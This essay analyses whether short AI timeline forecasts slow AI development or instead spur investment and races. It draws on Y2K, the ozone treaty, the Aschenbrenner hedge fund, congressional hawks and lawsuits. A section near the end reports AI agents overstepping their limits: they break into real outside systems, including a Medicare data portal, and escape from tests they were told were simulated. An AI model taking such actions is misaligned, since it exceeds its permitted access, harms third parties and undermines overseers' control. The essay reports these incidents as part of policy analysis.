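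Loeb agrees that people met the challenge of Y2K, but he is more interested in how it revealed that power, banking and telecommunications had come to depend on computers, so that even people who never used one relied on them. He traces the problem to dull technical standards that people adopted to save money. AI is now entering the same systems for the same reason, and Loeb worries that talk of doomsday distracts people from this. His essay doesn't support the idea that predicting a date for doomsday helps prevent it, and if anything it is an argument against publishing such dates.

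Four conditions help to explain why some warnings led to repairs and others to races.

| Warning | Is there a known fix? | Is the cause one that nobody profits from continuing? | Can those who must act see the hazard? | Can you stop without a rival gaining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes | Yes | Yes, by testing | Yes |
| Ozone | Mostly | No | Yes, from 1985 | Yes, under the treaty |
| German bomb | No | No | No | No |
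| Missile gap | No | No | Not until satellites | No |
| Short AI timelines | For the date, in outline | No | Partly | No |

Slowing AI down is simpler than making it safe. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use, as Kokotajlo suggests, although nobody has tried this on the scale he has in mind. A limit would delay superintelligence, but people would still need to work out how to control it.

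A more obvious difference is that nobody profited from the Y2K bug itself, so companies that heard the warning had no reason to compete for it. People who hear a warning about advanced AI may want to own the technology. In that respect, a short timeline resembles the 1939 letter, from which a government learned of both a danger and a weapon.

De Jager told sceptics that they didn't have to believe him, because they could enter 01/01/00 into their own systems and watch what happened. AI companies can test the models they have, and legislators can read the results, but the systems that worry forecasters most don't exist yet. De Jager also had a deadline that everyone accepted, whereas Kokotajlo's median forecast has moved several times since 2025, for good reasons, and a legislator who wants to wait can point to those changes.

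Rivalry may be the hardest condition to meet. A company that fixed its date bugs lost nothing to one that didn't, but an AI company that pauses may lose customers and staff to its competitors, and governments have the same worry about China. The ozone treaty is the hopeful precedent, because CFCs were profitable too. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty also banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, which reduced the advantage of staying out. Profit and rivalry were both obstacles at first, but the negotiators wrote rules that made them smaller. Mutual inspection of data centres, as Plan A proposes, would attempt the same for AI, though no AI company has a safe substitute to sell as DuPont did.

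## Who has acted on short AI timelines: investors, hawks or regulators

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks short timelines have fed a race, as the 1939 letter and the missile gap did. In March 2026 he argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that "doomers", people who warn that AI may destroy humanity, had wanted to slow AI down until someone could make it safe but had "only accelerated it". He thought their warnings of imminent change gave the AI companies free publicity, because doomers were nominally independent of the companies and had influence in Washington. He thought the warnings also helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

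Marcus was responding to an essay by Casey Mock, "Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal", about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. By Marcus's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted letting the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones that act without a human in the loop. Hegseth, the defense secretary, then signed a contract with OpenAI instead. In the opening of his essay, excerpted in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), Mock asks readers to imagine a six-year-old who sees a Happy Meal advertisement at every commercial break. Officials, likewise, had heard for at least three years that AI was the hinge of history, and Mock thought it was only a matter of time before one of them grabbed it. Doomers had expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and had not accounted for impulsiveness, bad faith and petty rivalry.

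The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence for this. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression, and he quotes no forecast that Hegseth relied on. Hegseth also wanted fewer restrictions on a model that already existed, and loosening them would not obviously speed up development of the next one.

### Was AI oversold?

Marcus also claims that the forecasts were badly wrong. His essay includes a passage from summer 2025, when he thought timelines of two or three years didn't "pass the sniff test". He wrote that language models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete people at anything except menial work such as autocompleting code, and he struggled to name a field in which they acted without human intervention.

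Marcus was wrong to think that AI would stay confined to menial work. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI said in November that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Marcus was right that the systems are unreliable, and nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the forecast dates could still be too early.

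Marcus's point about audiences holds despite this mistake and may even be stronger because of it. If AI had been oversold, investors would eventually have lost interest. An accurate forecast gives them a good reason to invest, which is the danger if AI arrives sooner than the forecasters said. Marcus also feared that people would ignore warnings about true AGI because they had heard too many false ones, but that worry depends on the earlier warnings being false.

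### Investors

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of someone investing on the basis of a short timeline. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and in June he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. He argued in the essay that AI was heading rapidly toward AGI and then superintelligence, that almost nobody had noticed, and that the United States must not fall behind. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials shared the essay eagerly. The fund's first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe.

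Aschenbrenner compared the moment to early 2020, when a few people saw the pandemic coming and all he could do was "buy masks and short the market". His fund was a similar private response to a public warning. But buying AI shares can help bring about what he predicted, whereas his responses to the pandemic did nothing to stop the virus. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

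Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed by Leopold Aschenbrenner because they thought he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Others agreed with his predictions but disliked his stoking a race with China. Some evidence suggests that his confidence also influenced other investors. When a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a sell-off in January 2025, his fund bought, and a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

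The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and grew enormously over the following months. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, it reached $45 billion, with three or four borrowed dollars for every dollar of its own. When AI shares fell in July 2026, its banks demanded more collateral, and it sold most of its public holdings to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at a discount. It was left with about $10 billion. (Another account puts its size before the crash at just over $20 billion.)

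Aschenbrenner still told investors in a November 24 letter to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The letter reported a 65% loss for the third quarter, though the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September.

Other investors were less patient, and in July they worried that spending on AI infrastructure had not produced clear returns. AI shares fell again in October, when investors reconsidered valuations and the cost of financing the expansion, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Investors sold twice in four months while prominent forecasters kept their dates or moved them earlier, which suggests that forecasts of superintelligence were not the main driver of investment.

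Most of the fund's early bets were on publicly traded shares, which limited how directly it could speed up AI. Buying such shares pays the previous owner, not the company, although higher prices make it easier for the company to raise money later. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that the fund's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $5 billion in November. Anthropic was then seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the stake was less than 0.5% of the company.

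Much more money came from investors who could look at sales. According to the Taiwanese news report *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026), Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, after third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter. Some of the buyers surely also believed in short timelines, but fast-growing revenue would have attracted investors anyway. Belief in short timelines probably increased investment in AI, but nobody has measured by how much.

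### Hawks

In November 2024, all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defense secretary would give the project's supplies national priority.

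The commission's proposal came five months after *Situational Awareness*. People in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, but the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). However, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had published its own plan for American technological victory in May 2024, a month before the essay. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the plan with the essay and concludes that mainstream security policy was already moving in Aschenbrenner's direction, though his essay was probably still influential.

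The commissioners talked about China rather than dates. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time. When the interviewer asked about the danger of humans losing control, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said most people would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. This supports Mock's argument better than the Hegseth episode does, because Kuiken treated a warning about losing control as another reason to get AGI first.

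Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States race to build it. The report gave no evidence for Helberg's claim. The article likened the unsupported claim to the missile gap.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern commented on the article, citing the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently talked to investors, researchers and officials in China. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in an arms race in late 2024, because people there expected to catch up quickly after anyone else's breakthrough. Gwern asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. China would then know that AGI was possible and would have a strong reason to build its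 own. The result would be an arms race like the one Merton described, although by Hsu's account only one country had started racing.

The commission can only advise, and in February 2025 it was still circulating the report among lawmakers, who were busy with the budget. Its proposal would have sped up American AI development, but hawks also favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, which slow development there. Short timelines can strengthen the case for both policies, so the hawks' effect on the global pace is less clearly an acceleration than their effect on the American pace.

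### What Vice President Vance took from AI 2027

JD Vance is the most powerful person known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

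SE Gyges had argued that readers took the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China. Gyges thought the interview showed that the scenario had failed, if its aim was to make the White House take a pause seriously. Gyges blamed the writing, because so much of the story is about a Chinese rival that the thriller plot obscures the safety argument. Gyges also noted that only an American AI ever turns out to be safe in the story, so making AI safe and beating China amount to the same goal.

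A defender of *AI 2027* replied that Gyges had misread the scenario, since China doesn't pause in either ending and everyone dies because America decides to race. But the defender conceded that Vance's reading might be a partial success that was "actually worse than a failure".

The defender is right about the plot, but that doesn't answer Vance. He correctly understood that China keeps going in this story. The Americans can risk slowing down because they are ahead and have far more computing power, so a vice president who doubts that lead could finish the scenario more afraid of pausing than before. Vance didn't rule out a pause, and we don't know what he would have said without reading the scenario. The interview shows only that someone with the power to act read the forecast and was not persuaded to slow down.

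### Employees, legislators and courts

People have also used warnings about AI to argue for restraint, especially in 2026. That summer, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for government power to slow AI development. This was unusual because many of them would be slowing their own work.

Legislators were hearing from both forecasters and companies. Two weeks after Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though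 Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

Someone who forecasts disaster in two years as a self-defeating warning wants the government to act now, while there is still time to prepare. Because Anthropic's draft requires the danger to be "imminent", the government would have to wait until it was close enough to prove in court. If an intelligence explosion lasted only months, that could be too late.

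On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

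Of all the responses to AI warnings, the lawsuit comes closest to supporting the argument that short timeline forecasts are self-defeating. The plaintiffs heard a warning, repeated it in court and asked for a halt. But the warning came from the people building AI, and it was about how dangerous AI is, not when it will arrive. The lawsuit also won't slow anything unless a judge rules for the plaintiffs.

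### Warnings or incidents?

Another explanation for the push for restraint in 2026 is that AI agents had started breaking into other people's computers. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government wasn't told until September. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins.

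Governments responded directly to these events. In November, Information Age ran the headline *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because it had found that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

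The incidents better explain what these governments did. An official can investigate a break-in without taking a view on when superintelligence will arrive, much as NORAD's staff could watch their warning system crash when they changed the date. The lawsuit and the petition are harder to attribute, because the people behind them could draw on years of warnings as well as the news.

Forecasts may still have influenced how people understood the incidents. An official who has read *AI 2027* might see an escaped agent as an early sign of losing control, while one who hasn't might see an ordinary security failure. If so, the forecast prepared people to react but did not prompt the reaction by itself. Showing even this would require officials to say that a forecast changed how they read the reports.

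### How worried is the public?

The forecasters didn't expect much alarm. *AI 2027* predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem in 2027. The AI Futures Project defended that figure a few weeks after publication. It expected AI's most frightening abilities to stay secret, and pointed out that it is hard to raise the share of people who name a problem in the Gallup poll even when many worry about it, as with climate change, which had just scored 1%.

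Gallup will not have the 2027 results until next year, but the first of those reasons already looks doubtful. Companies have disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and newspapers have covered them widely. The second may be enough to keep the number low anyway. People can name only what worries them most, and someone who names the cost of living may still want strict rules for AI.

The group also seems not to have expected its warning to alarm the country, since it predicted only 4% two years later, in a story where AI was by then far more dangerous. If the real figure turns out much higher, the public will have reacted more than the forecasters expected, though probably more because of the incidents than the scenario.

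### Has AI slowed down?

No slowdown is visible so far. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which is how the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* begins.

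Growth in AI computing power has slowed since 2023 but is still very fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This slowdown isn't evidence that *AI 2027* was a self-defeating warning, because the slower rate dates from 2024, the year before the scenario came out. Capacity to run AI agents grew even faster than chip sales, by an estimated 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running them.

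These figures can't show whether AI would have advanced even faster if nobody had published a warning. But no company is known to have cancelled a training run because of a short timeline forecast, and no law has delayed one.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.
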